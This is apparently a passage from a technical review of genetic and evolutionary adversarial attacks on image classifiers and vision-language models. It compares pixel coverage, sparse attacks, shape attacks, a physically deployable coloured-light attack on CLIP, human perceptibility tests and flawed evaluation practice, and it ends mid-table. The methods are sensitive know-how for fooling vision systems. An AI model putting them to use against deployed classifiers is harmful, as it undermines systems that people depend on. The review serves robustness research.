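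Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, add that tracing a front accurately takes more sets of weights than there are aims. They discuss the Tchebycheff method, an alternative to the weighted sum that can reach any part of the front. In its usual form, it minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any aim from its best value. With equal weights, it would select candidate B from the earlier example, whose largest shortfall is 0.35, compared with 0.55 for A and C. The method still needs a separate search for each set of weights.

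### Several measures of strength in MOS-Attack

MOS-Attack is also a multi-objective attack, but all eight of its objectives measure attack strength. It limits visibility with a fixed L∞ bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It is a white-box attack that uses gradients instead of a genetic algorithm.

The eight aims are loss functions, formulas that measure how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Examples are the logit margin and −log p for the true label. An attack needs such formulas because success is a yes-or-no result with no useful gradient. MOS-Attack optimises a small set of perturbations together, and the value of each loss function comes from the perturbation that scores highest on it, so one perturbation can score well on some of the functions while another scores well on the rest.

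Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 17 models designed to resist attacks. With five perturbations per image, its success rate was about 2 to 4 percentage points higher than a standard attack's with one loss function and five restarts. It was about as strong as eight separate attacks, one for each loss function.

The eight loss functions rarely conflicted. Of the perturbations that mattered to the result, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet scored well on all eight. A version with only three well-chosen functions was nearly as strong. The attack therefore combines different ways of measuring the same aim, and its results don't show how much strength an attacker would lose by making the perturbation fainter.

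## How much of the image ends up altered

Some attacks recolour a single pixel, and others change every pixel slightly. The share of pixels a perturbation alters, called its coverage, depends on how the attack measures visibility, which perturbations its encoding can represent, and how its genetic operators add and remove changes.

### Coverage under each norm

In the linear classifier used earlier, the 3,072 weights each have a size of 0.01, and the attacker has to lower the score by 1. An L∞ limit restricts only the largest change to any single value, so the best perturbation changes all 3,072 values, by about 8 steps out of 255. Because the weights are equal in size, the best L2 perturbation is the same.

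An L0 limit gives a very different result. If each colour value can move by 0.5, changing one lowers the score by at most 0.005, so the attacker has to change at least 200 values, or 6.5% of the total. Each moves by about 128 steps, which is easy to see. The 200 values fit into 67 pixels (6.5% of the image) if the attacker changes all three colours of each pixel, but they could also be spread across 200 pixels (19.5%).

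L2 and L∞ perturbations differ once the weights do. Suppose that 72 values have weights of size 0.1 and the other 3,000 have weights of size 0.001:

| Limit | Change to the 72 influential values | Change to the other 3,000 | L2 | Colour values altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 25 steps each | 25 steps each | 5.43 | 100% |
| L2 | 35 steps each | 0.35 steps each | 1.18 | 100%, or 2.3% after rounding |
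| L0 | 128 steps for 20 of them | None | 2.24 | 0.65% |

The L2 perturbation changes each value in proportion to its weight, so it formally alters the whole image. But saving the image rounds a change of 0.35 steps to zero, which reduces coverage from 100% to 2.3% of the colour values with almost no loss of strength. A coverage figure for an L2 attack therefore depends on whether the researchers measured it before or after saving the image.

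Many attacks limit both the number of changes and their size. With equal weights of 0.01, the number of altered values multiplied by the change to each must come to at least 100:

| Largest change allowed | Values needed | Share of values | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (128 steps) | 200 | 6.5% | 7.07 |
| 0.1 (26 steps) | 1,000 | 32.6% | 3.16 |
| 0.05 (13 steps) | 2,000 | 65.1% | 2.24 |
| 0.033 (8 steps) | 3,072 | 100% | 1.80 |

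If the total change stays the same, altering half as many pixels doubles the change to each and raises L2 by 41%. A fitness function that penalises L2 or MSE therefore tends to favour high coverage when many pixels have similar influence. To keep coverage low, the fitness function has to count the altered pixels, as one of TM-EVO's terms does, or the encoding has to allow only a few.

### What mutation and cleaning do without selection

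The genetic operators also push coverage towards a particular level, regardless of what the fitness function rewards. The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement of any published attack.

Suppose each gene holds the change to one colour value. In every generation, mutation fills an untouched gene with probability p, and pixel cleaning then empties any gene with probability q. If a share c of the genes is altered now, the expected share in the next generation is

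(1 − q) · (c + (1 − c) · p)

Crossover doesn't affect this average, because it only moves genes between candidates. Without selection, the share settles where filling and emptying balance:

settled share = (1 − q)p ÷ (1 − (1 − q)(1 − p))

With p = 0.005 and q = 0.01, this is about 33%. When both probabilities are small, the result is close to p/(p + q), so the ratio between them matters far more than their size. Keeping p at 0.005 and varying q gives:

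| Chance of emptying a gene (q) | Colour values altered | Pixels altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 12% |

The last column assumes that a pixel's three colour values change independently. A pixel counts as altered if any of them has changed, so a search that alters a third of the colour values alters more than two thirds of the pixels. Cleaning whole pixels instead of single colour values would bring these two proportions closer together.

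The share of altered genes also takes time to settle. With p = 0.005 and q = 0.01, its distance from the settled value halves about every 46 generations. After 64 generations, a population that began with every gene altered would still have 59% altered, while one that began with 1% altered would have 21%. In a short search, the starting noise can affect coverage as much as the operators do.

In the universal attack of Wang and colleagues, fewer candidates mutate as the search goes on, so the average mutation rate p falls from 0.003 to 0.001. If cleaning emptied 1% of the genes throughout, the level at which coverage settles would fall from 23% to 9%. The attack actually switches cleaning off below the visibility limit, and mutation alone would then slowly raise coverage again.

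GenAttack starts with noise across the whole image and has no cleaning step, so close to 100% of pixels stay altered. POBA-GA's mutation multiplies existing changes, so it can't alter an untouched pixel, and a child can have more altered pixels than either parent only by inheriting them from both.

### How selection shifts the balance

Selection raises coverage where changes help the attack and lowers it where they don't. Children that lose useful changes tend to fail. If this makes useful changes half as likely to disappear, the effective q falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and about 50% of the genes where changes help stay altered. If a visibility penalty makes useless changes twice as likely to disappear, q rises to 0.02, and only about 20% of the genes where changes don't help stay altered.

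These effects are weak when a candidate has many genes, because the fitness function scores the whole candidate at once. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 colour values. If 33% of them are altered, cleaning removes about 500 changes in each generation and mutation adds about 500 others. It is impossible to tell from one score which of these thousand changes mattered, so for many genes the share altered drifts towards the level that the operators set. TM-EVO avoids part of this problem by querying the model after cleaning and reversing any removal that weakens the attack.

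Evidence from gradient-based attacks suggests that choosing which altered pixels to drop is easier than choosing new ones to add. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that uses gradients for both choices. The estimated contribution of a pixel that is already altered is often far more reliable than the predicted gain from altering a new one. A designer with few queries might therefore use them to check removals.

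### One pixel and a few pixels

The best-known attack that alters very few pixels is in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017). Each candidate lists the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search uses differential evolution, which normally makes a child by taking one candidate and adding part of the difference between two others. It keeps 400 candidates for up to 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. The fitness is the model's probability for the target label or the true label, with no penalty for how much the pixel's colour changes.

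On the CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel fooled three classifiers on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of images. The attack succeeded on 63.5% to 72.9% of images in a version of the test set from the website Kaggle, but many of those images already contained blur, rotation or stray pixels. On ImageNet, it fooled AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, on 16.0% of images. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of a 227×227 ImageNet image.

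In the linear classifier with equal weights, changing one pixel could shift the score by at most 0.015, when a shift of 1 was required. If a one-pixel attack succeeds, then, either the image was already close to the boundary or the network is unusually sensitive to that pixel. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary, spread-out perturbations may resist one-pixel changes, and vice versa. Testing a network against one kind of perturbation therefore can't replace testing it against the other.

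Su and colleagues limit the number of altered pixels to hide the change. They also show an image from an earlier attack where changes to about 4% of the pixels are obvious, whereas a perturbation of a few steps can cover the whole image unnoticed. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) allows five pixels to change but also controls their distortion through the fitness function. The average change was 19.39 steps per colour, and the altered images looked similar to or better than those from the one-pixel attack. That judgement rests on example images, but it illustrates how changing more pixels can make each change fainter.

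DEceit, the attack in *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020), also uses differential evolution and takes the maximum number of pixels it may alter as an input. Setting this maximum to the number of pixels in the image removes the restriction. EvoBA, which Zarzecki and Arabas describe in their overview of earlier attacks, instead tries to minimise L0 by mutating a few pixels at a time.

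Recent comparisons usually allow more than one pixel. *GreedyPixel* (2025) tests a sparse attack with limits of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 (1% of the image) and 50 on ImageNet (0.1%). According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the current standard test is sparse-AutoAttack. It runs two white-box attacks and a black-box random search called Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. On models trained against sparse perturbations, Sparse-RS alone leaves 35% to 61% of images unbroken.

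### Fewer pixels and a smaller total change

An attack that limits only the number of altered pixels often sets them to extreme colours. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, tried to reduce both that number and the total change. Their attack, SA-MOO, starts with 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 or 150 on ImageNet. It changes each pixel's red, green and blue values by −1, 0 or 1, where 1 is the full range. After the result is clipped to valid colours, a change of 1 sets a value to its maximum and a change of −1 sets it to its minimum.

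The search keeps only two candidates. Crossover exchanges some of their pixels, and mutation replaces some pixels with others elsewhere in the image. Selection works like Deb's feasibility rules, favoring the candidate with the lower L2 when both succeed.

Because SA-MOO permits only three values, it can lower L2 only by setting changes to zero or by choosing pixels and directions that need less movement to reach an extreme colour. Lowering L2 therefore also tends to reduce the number of altered pixels. A search with freely adjustable colours can instead make every change slightly fainter and leave all the pixels altered.

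Williams and Li attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training, allowing 1,000 queries per image. They also tested SA-MOO with ordinary Pareto dominance, a version of Sparse-RS adapted to use their ranking, and GreedyFool, a white-box attack:

| Attack | Untargeted success | Pixels altered | SSIM | Targeted success | Pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 84.4% | 15.0 | 0.95 | 44.2% | 18.4 |
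| SA-MOO, ordinary dominance | 82.5% | 19.6 | 0.95 | 8.6% | 23.5 |
| Adapted Sparse-RS | 83.5% | 21.1 | 0.92 | 44.2% | 21.2 |
| GreedyFool | 16.5% | 1,000 | 0.99 | 2.4% | 1,001 |

The caption of their results table swaps the targeted and untargeted figures, but the accompanying text makes clear which are which.

SA-MOO altered about 29% fewer pixels than Sparse-RS in untargeted attacks and 13% fewer in targeted ones, with nearly the same success rates. GreedyFool altered almost all of the 1,024 pixels but had the highest SSIM because each change was tiny, so the number of altered pixels is a poor guide to visibility. GreedyFool rarely succeeded, though, so its averages may reflect only the easiest images.

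The ranking rule made a large difference in targeted attacks. Each colour value in a pixel has a 30% chance of starting unchanged, so about 23.4 of the 24 pixels are altered at the start. With ordinary dominance, the final average was still 23.5. The population of two may explain this, since ordinary dominance can give one of the two places to a faint candidate that doesn't fool the model. Crossover made no difference, which is also unsurprising with only two candidates.

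The published L2 figures need correcting before anyone compares them with those of other attacks. Williams and Li report an average L2 of 11.92 for the targeted attacks, which change an average of 18.4 pixels, or about 55 colour values. No colour value can change by more than 1, so the average L2 can't exceed about 7.4. The figures make sense as squared L2, in which case the true norm would be about 3.5.

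On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, SA-MOO succeeded on 99.2% of images and altered 134 pixels on average. The adapted Sparse-RS succeeded on 97.2% and altered 147, while SAPF, a white-box attack, succeeded on 93.1% and altered 3,371. The average difference in SSIM between SA-MOO and Sparse-RS was only 0.01 to 0.04 on the adversarially trained classifiers, although Williams and Li show one image on which SA-MOO has an SSIM of 0.998 and Sparse-RS 0.867.

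### Scattered pixels and solid patches

Perturbations that alter the same number of pixels can still differ in how those pixels are arranged. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) compares scattered pixels with rows, columns, diagonals and square patches. It tests attacks on four multimodal models, which match images to text descriptions, and two ordinary image classifiers. Each attack altered 4, 9 or 16 pixels and used differential evolution with up to 30,000 queries.

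A solid shape takes fewer numbers to encode than scattered pixels. Sixteen scattered pixels need 80 numbers, because each pixel has two coordinates and three colour values. A solid patch of 16 pixels needs 50, because the attack stores only one position along with the 16 colours.

Scattered pixels generally worked best on five of the six models. On CLIP, targeted attacks succeeded on 68% of images with 16 scattered pixels and on 50% with a patch. The exception was ALIGN, whose image encoder is a convolutional network. A 16-pixel patch, which covered 0.019% of the image, succeeded against ALIGN on 74% of images in targeted attacks and 99% in untargeted ones.

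Botocan and colleagues also ran random searches with the same number of queries, a baseline that many studies of evolutionary attacks omit. A random patch fooled ALIGN on about 85% of images in the untargeted test, and evolution added about 14 percentage points, so much of the attack's success came from the shape of the perturbation. With 100 images per model, differences of a few points could be due to chance, including the slight advantage of patches over scattered pixels on AltCLIP at 16 pixels.

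The researchers suggest that scattered pixels work well on vision transformers because these models divide an image into square tokens, and scattered changes affect more of them. They attribute ALIGN's weakness to its small convolutional filters, which a compact patch can dominate. But ResNet-50, one of the two ordinary classifiers, is also convolutional and was more vulnerable to scattered pixels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, since the models also differ in training data and in how they choose labels.

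Coverage also depends on image size. Botocan and colleagues write that one pixel of a 32×32 image is 10.24% of its area, but the correct figure is about 0.1%. The 16 pixels they altered in a 224×224 image cover 0.032% of it, less than a third of the share that one pixel covers in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. They also altered images after the model's resizing step. An attacker who can only submit the original file would have less control, because resizing blends neighbouring pixels.

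### Coverage from overlapping shapes

A shape-based encoding can cover much of an image with few numbers. Williams and Li (2022), in *Art-Attack*, placed transparent circles, triangles or rectangles over CIFAR-10 images. Seven numbers describe a circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The algorithm mutates a single set of shapes and keeps the new version if its fitness is higher. It uses GenAttack's fitness function and clips every change to an L∞ limit of 0.05.

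The researchers attacked three classifiers with up to 10,000 queries per image and target label:

| Shapes | Targeted success with 5 | Targeted success with more |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | 54% to 59% | 94% to 99% (100 circles) |
| Triangles | 73% to 81% | 90% to 96% (35 triangles) |
| Rectangles | 75% to 83% | 89% to 96% (35 rectangles) |

The size limits explain part of the difference. A circle's radius can't exceed 5.3 pixels on these images, while triangles and rectangles have no such limit. Five randomly placed circles cover roughly 13% of the image, and five randomly placed rectangles cover about 41%. The circles' lower success rate with five shapes is consistent with their lower coverage.

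Williams and Li argue that limiting the circles' radius makes the noise sparser, and that noise in local patches exploits the classifiers better. This holds for each circle but not for the whole perturbation, because a hundred random circles would cover about 90% of the image. The most successful version therefore probably altered most of the pixels. Testing different radius limits with the same total coverage would show whether the small patches themselves helped.

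In the same tests, one-pixel attacks reached 4% to 10% targeted success and five-pixel attacks 13% to 27%. The comparison table gives the one-pixel attack an L∞ distance of 0.0007, which can't be right for a pixel that may take any colour. The figure fits an average over all 3,072 colour values in the image, which would mean that each value in the altered pixel moved by about 180 steps. The circle attack altered far more of the image, but its largest change was about 13 steps.

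*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes other attacks that use lines, curves or rearranged pixels. In each, the designer decides before the search which parts of an image can change together.

### A triangle of coloured light

An attacker can also restrict coverage by limiting the size of a single shape. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, evolved a triangle of coloured light, which they could recreate with a flashlight, a coloured sheet and a paper cut-out. Nine numbers describe the triangle's position, size and colour, and the angles of its corners on a circle. The search used a population of 50 for up to 200 generations.

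The fitness function lowers the probability of the true label and makes the model's output more uncertain. It doesn't measure visibility, which depends on two settings that the researchers fixed beforehand:

- α, called the transparency, sets how strongly the light's colour covers the picture. A higher value makes the light more opaque.
- γ sets the largest radius of the circle as a share of the image's shorter side.

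Raising either α or γ increased the attack's success rate against four versions of CLIP. The attack was weak with α below 0.3, much stronger at 0.5, and only slightly stronger still at 0.7. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3 also helped, but Zhao and colleagues found that the light then resembled "a broad global occlusion". They chose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.2.

The largest triangle that fits in a circle of radius r has an area of about 1.3r². If r is γ times the side of a square image, the triangle covers at most 1.3% of the image at γ = 0.1, 5.2% at 0.2 and 11.7% at 0.3. Surprisingly, the largest setting still looked like a global occlusion. Either the light spread beyond the triangle, or a bright patch over an important object can dominate a picture at about 12% coverage. The researchers based their choice of γ on their own impression and didn't test it with viewers.

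With the chosen settings, the lighting attack lowered accuracy from 97% to 29% on OpenCLIP, from 98% to 23% on Meta-CLIP, from 98% to 36% on EVA-CLIP and from 93% to 11% on OpenAI CLIP. These drops are larger than those from the wrinkle attack, which can distort the whole image. But the lighting attack could use about 10,000 evaluations per image and the wrinkle attack only 350, so the results don't show that a small bright patch is inherently stronger.

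One of the lighting attack's comparisons is also hard to explain. Accuracy on OpenCLIP fell to 44% when the fitness was the true label's probability, and to 31% when it was the logarithm of that probability. The gap was also 12 to 14 points on two other models. Both measures rank candidates in the same order, and tournament selection uses only the order, so the choice between them should not affect the search. Something else must have differed between the runs, so it is uncertain how much the fitness function contributed.

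### How many different perturbations a search finds

Coverage can also mean the share of possible adversarial perturbations that a search discovers. A robustness tester may want different failures for the same image, for example to use as training data. A genetic algorithm usually converges on one kind, because the descendants of a successful candidate displace other candidates.

Wang and colleagues note that larger tournaments speed up convergence but can make it premature. Suppose one candidate in a population of 50 wins every tournament it enters. Through copying alone, it would fill more than 90% of the population after seven generations if each tournament had two candidates, and after three if each had five. Crossover between near-identical candidates then produces little that is new, so the search depends mostly on mutation.

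Differential evolution can slow the loss of variety among candidates. In Su and colleagues' version, each child competes only with its own parent, so one strong candidate can't immediately displace the rest. Botocan and colleagues build each child from the current best candidate and keep the fittest 300 of all parents and children, which gives up much of that protection. NSGA-II's crowding distance doesn't guarantee varied perturbations either, because it spreads out the candidates' scores. Two candidates that alter opposite corners of an image count as identical if their strength and visibility scores match.

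The simplest way to find more failures is to run the search again from a different random start. Wang, Enoch and Kim (2022) report in *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm* that repeated runs on the same image found attacks with different wrong labels. They don't give the number of runs or labels, so we can't tell how common this variety is. If a particular wrong label appears in 20% of runs, ten runs still have an 11% chance of missing it.

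The encoding also limits what the search can find. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of features and then rebuilds the image from them. The genetic algorithm changes these features (128 for handwritten digits), so changing one can affect many pixels. Even with no added noise, the rebuilt image differs slightly from the original. The fitness function doesn't count this difference because it measures the perturbation from the rebuilt image.

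The attack fooled the classifiers on all of the first 100 images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it made one 9 look so close to a 4 that a person might also read it as a 4. Many targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 failed or badly distorted the image, and those that succeeded mostly involved similar categories, such as cats and dogs. The researchers explain that the changes have to follow patterns the autoencoder has learned, so restarting the search can't produce any others.

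A tester can also search for each wrong label directly. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches on each of their Kaggle images, one for each wrong category, and found that changing a single pixel could produce an average of 1.7 to 2.3 different wrong labels per image, depending on the classifier. This takes nine times as many searches but doesn't rely on the population reaching a different label by chance.

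## Whether the gains hold for human viewers and in fair comparisons

A fitness function can only improve the measure of visibility it contains. People may not notice the improvement, and an apparent advantage over another attack may come from how researchers compared the two.

### Equal limits, unequal visibility

Perturbations with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in how noticeable they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which ten people each viewed 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. All four attacks had a limit of 16 steps out of 255. The viewers picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% each from M-Attack (the attack on closed models mentioned earlier) and its successor, M-Attack-V2. None of the four is a genetic attack, but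 GenAttack uses the same kind of limit.

These percentages only rank the attacks. All 40 images contained a perturbation, although the instructions said that half did. Viewers picked 20 of the 40, so the four rates had to average 50%. A rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of M-Attack's images would pass as unaltered.

In a separate test, participants labelled 25 images from M-Attack-V2 and 25 originals as "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered images at a limit of 16 steps and 27.4% at 8 steps. The paper concludes that 58% of the images pass the human check at the larger limit. But whether people can see the perturbation depends on how often they also flag originals. If they flag 42% of the originals too, they can't see it, but if they flag only 5%, they often can. Accuracy on the originals was lower at 8 steps, which fits with people guessing more when the changes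 are fainter.

The largest body of evidence comes from *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing "unrestricted" attacks, which change an image without limiting the size of the perturbation. In more than 30,000 crowdsourced ratings, people easily told the altered images from real ones, although earlier papers had called such attacks imperceptible. The ratings also gave preliminary evidence that the attacks with high success rates are not the ones people find hard to see.

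*SCOOTER* uses a margin of ±0.2 in the ratings to decide whether a change is imperceptible. A margin is useful because a study may find no significant difference simply for lack of ratings. *SCOOTER*'s forerunner, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), reported that few papers on unrestricted attacks ran tests with human viewers and that none of those tests gave statistically significant results.

Sample size matters even more for comparing two similar fitness functions. If people detect 60% of the images from one and 50% from the other, a study needs nearly 400 judgements per function to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if each person gives many of the answers.

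### How the viewing task changes the result

A detection rate also depends on what viewers see and which answers they can give. *IAP* (2025) presents an attack that puts a faint patch where people are unlikely to notice it. The researchers showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of images, each with one original and one altered version. Participants could answer that the left image, the right image, both or neither looked adversarial. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for IAP and 94.5% for MPGD, a rival patch attack.

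The wording of the question can't explain a gap that large. But the 4.2% can't be compared with results from a forced choice between two images, where a person who sees no difference is right half the time. If everyone who answered "both clean" had been forced to guess, IAP's detection rate would have been close to 50%.

A three-way choice is harder to interpret. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces so that others can't easily train an image generator to imitate the person. Twenty-six volunteers compared originals with altered versions and could pick one image as altered or answer that the two were the same. With the noise limited to 4/255, they picked the altered image in 35% of 780 judgements. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%, but people who see no difference should answer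 "the same", so some of the 35% may be real detections. The number of wrong picks would help separate detection from guessing, because guessing would produce about as many wrong picks as right ones.

Viewing time in a human test should suit the intended use. *AUV-Fusion* (2025), a paper on attacking shopping recommendations, showed 100 volunteers pairs of product photographs for five seconds, to match how long shoppers typically look. A moderator examining a suspicious upload would have more time.

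Other studies show one image at a time. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each image for two seconds and then rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. They saw 25 originals and 25 images from each of three attacks. The originals provide a baseline, since ordinary photographs can have blemishes too. The paper's own attack, AIR, was the least noticeable of the three.

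Instructions can also make people better at detecting changes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 single images after seeing one unaltered example and one "highly perturbed" example at 8/255, a standard limit in robustness tests. Viewers who have just seen such noise will probably detect more of it than people who don't expect an attack.

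The most useful test of a fitness function would compare images from two versions of the same search, matched for success rate, and measure imperceptibility and natural appearance separately.

### GPT-4o in place of people

GPT-4o, rather than human viewers, rated how natural the images from the wrinkle and lighting attacks looked. A model can rate thousands of images cheaply, but its ratings are evidence of human perception only if researchers have compared them with people's ratings of the same kind of image.

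GPT-4o may be an unreliable judge of adversarial images because it also reads pictures through a neural network, and perturbations can transfer between networks. It might call a plainly altered image natural because the attack has misled it, or react to a pattern that people can't see. Its naturalness ratings also don't measure imperceptibility.

A model judge should be tested on differences as small as those it will have to measure. It could agree with people that a glaring patch is more visible than faint noise and still be useless for comparing images produced with two different weights in a fitness function. *SCOOTER* proposes using its human ratings to develop a measure closer to human perception, and the same ratings could be used to test a model judge.

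The fitness function should also exclude the judge. A genetic algorithm keeps changes that raise the fitness score, including those that exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge's high rating would no longer be independent evidence. Hu and colleagues avoided this by using SSIM and LPIPS during the search and GPT-4o only afterwards.

### L2 and SSIM in the same genetic attack

If a better quality measure makes the changes less visible, replacing L2 with SSIM should improve the images. Chitic tried both measures in a doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, with a targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack used one image from each of the ten categories and aimed at each of the other nine labels, for 90 searches per measure. Each search continued until the classifier gave the target label a probability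 of at least 0.95.

The L2 and SSIM versions both succeeded every time and took about 42 generations on average. Neither set of images looked clearly better to Chitic. The L2 version left more pixels unchanged and took 0.03 seconds per generation, compared with 0.15 for the SSIM version, so Chitic recommends L2. The thesis reports no viewer test for this comparison.

The fitness weights may explain why the choice of measure mattered so little. With p as the target label's probability, the fitness using L2 is

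fitness = A·p − B·L2

The weight B is 1/L2. The weight A is 1,000/p when p is below 0.001, 100/p from there up to 0.01, and 10/p above that. If the program calculated these weights separately for every candidate, they would cancel out p and L2. A·p would always be 1,000, 100 or 10 and B·L2 would always be 1, so fitness would fall as the attack progressed.

Since the attack works, the program probably calculated the weights once per generation from a single candidate. In that case, raising p by 1% adds between 0.1 and 10 points, while lowering L2 by 1% adds 0.01, so attack strength would count between 10 and 1,000 times as much as visibility. The comparison therefore can't show whether SSIM would produce better-looking images if it influenced the search substantially.

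In tests on larger ImageNet photographs, Chitic set the weight of the fitness function's visibility term to zero and still judged the altered images indistinguishable from the originals. The changes probably stayed faint because each mutation was only one colour step. Good-looking images are therefore weak evidence that a visibility term helps, unless the same search without it produces worse-looking ones.

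### How averages reward failure

As the results on handwritten digits showed earlier, averaging the size of the perturbation over successes only can make a weaker attack look less visible. Suppose two attacks target the same 100 images, of which 60 are easy to attack and 40 are difficult:

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on the 60 easy images | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| L2 on the 40 difficult images | Always fails | 5.0 |
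| Success rate | 60% | 100% |
| Average L2 over successes | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Attack B makes a smaller change than attack A on every image where A succeeds, and it also succeeds on the images where A fails. A looks about 30% less visible by average L2 only because B's average includes those difficult images.

Comparing L2 only on the 60 images where both attacks succeeded gives the right order, 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B, but ignores B's extra successes. A curve of success rate against the permitted L2 uses all 100 images. At a limit of 1.5, A succeeds on none and B on 60%. At 2.0, both succeed on 60%, and at 5.0, A is still at 60% while B reaches 100%. If a table has room for only one number, the median L2, counting failures as infinite, also ranks B first, but it can't be used for an attack that fails on more than half of the images.

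Van der Blij (2021) encountered this problem with real attacks in *Exploiting neuron activation values for creating adversarial examples*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology. It introduces GenNeuAct, a genetic attack whose fitness function rewards activations inside the network that are typical of a wrong label. It compares GenNeuAct with five gradient-based attacks on two sets of medical measurements and two sets of small images. BIM repeats the step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and RFGSM adds a random start.

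The fast gradient sign method had the lowest success rate but appeared to perform best on average distance. Van der Blij recognised that the other attacks had higher averages mostly because they succeeded on more examples. The table gives the average success rate across all tests, and the effect of adversarial training on one dataset, measurements of breast cancer cells:

| Attack | Average success | Change in success after adversarial training | Change in average distance |
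|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Nearly 100% | 0.0 points | +0.016 |
| GenNeuAct | 79% | −1.6 points | +0.095 |
| RFGSM | 64% | −29.0 points | −0.009 |
| BIM | 44% | −34.4 points | −0.014 |
| DeepFool | 40% | −11.6 points | +0.023 |
| FGSM | 25% | −12.8 points | +0.002 |

After adversarial training, BIM's success rate fell by 34 points, and the average size of its perturbations also fell. The average probably fell because the examples that needed larger changes became failures and were no longer counted, not because the training helped BIM find smaller changes. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack didn't change, so the training's effect on that attack shows only in the size of its perturbations.

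The ranking also depends on settings. Van der Blij varied c, the constant that multiplies the penalty for failure in Carlini and Wagner's attack. With c at 0.001, the attack rarely succeeded on Fashion-MNIST. As c increased, it eventually succeeded almost every time, but the average distance kept rising. The same attack could therefore rank almost anywhere in a comparison of methods, depending on c. The thesis recommends balancing separate terms for success and distance, but GenNeuAct's own fitness function does not have them.

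The other attacks ran with their default settings. For the fast gradient sign method, a low limit on the perturbation produces both few successes and small distances, so its results mostly reflect that limit. DeepFool's success rate of 40% is surprisingly low for a method that normally continues until the label changes, which suggests that the default settings stopped it too early. GenNeuAct might not keep its lead if those attacks were tuned.

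### Matching success, images and queries

Researchers should compare visibility at equal success rates, or success rates at an equal visibility limit. They should also shrink every successful perturbation in the same way before measuring it, for example with the binary search described earlier. Otherwise, an attack that stops at its first success may look worse only because its excess perturbation was not removed. Measuring the saved image files, after rounding, also treats all attacks alike.

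Testing attacks on the same images lets researchers compare them image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on 70 of 100 images and another on 60. If the first succeeds on all 60 of those plus ten more, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because two equally good attacks would produce such a one-sided result only about 0.2% of the time. If instead 25 images are fooled by the first attack alone and 15 by the second alone, equally good attacks would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time.

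Counting generations instead of queries can reverse a ranking. Chitic compared a classic evolutionary algorithm, which replaces up to 32 of its 160 candidates per generation, with an adapted one that changes 150. The adapted version needed fewer generations in all four tests, and the thesis concludes that it performs better. Multiplying the average number of generations by the number of new candidates gives a different picture:

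| Original and target label | Classic: generations | Adapted: generations | Classic: new images | Adapted: new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird to cat | 2,173 | 1,629 | 70,000 | 244,000 |
| Plane to truck | 1,548 | 1,195 | 50,000 | 179,000 |
| Dog to car | 1,199 | 907 | 38,000 | 136,000 |
| Ship to horse | 2,582 | 2,378 | 83,000 | 357,000 |

The classic version needs less than a third as many queries as the adapted version if the program doesn't score unchanged candidates again. The adapted version may still be faster on a tester's own graphics processor, which can score a whole population at once, but the classic version would be much cheaper against a service that charges for every image.

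The same applies to population size. In Chitic's tests on ImageNet photographs, increasing the population from 40 to 160 reduced the average number of generations from 2,957 to 2,256 and lowered L2 by about 7%. But the number of candidates scored rose from about 118,000 to 361,000, and the thesis chose a population of 40.

### Counting the queries of failed searches

Query counts that leave out failures have the same weakness as average distances that do. Zarzecki and Arabas report how long each of their seven optimisers took to find a first success, averaged over successful runs only. They label the unit as queries, but the values make sense only as iterations, and an optimiser tests 500 candidates in each iteration. A run could last up to 500 iterations, so one that never succeeded would have used 250,000 queries.

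The table shows this applied to CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.2 and a visibility weight of 0.1. JADE is another self-adjusting form of differential evolution, and INFO moves candidates towards weighted averages of other candidates.

| Optimiser | Success | Iterations to first success | Queries per successful run | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
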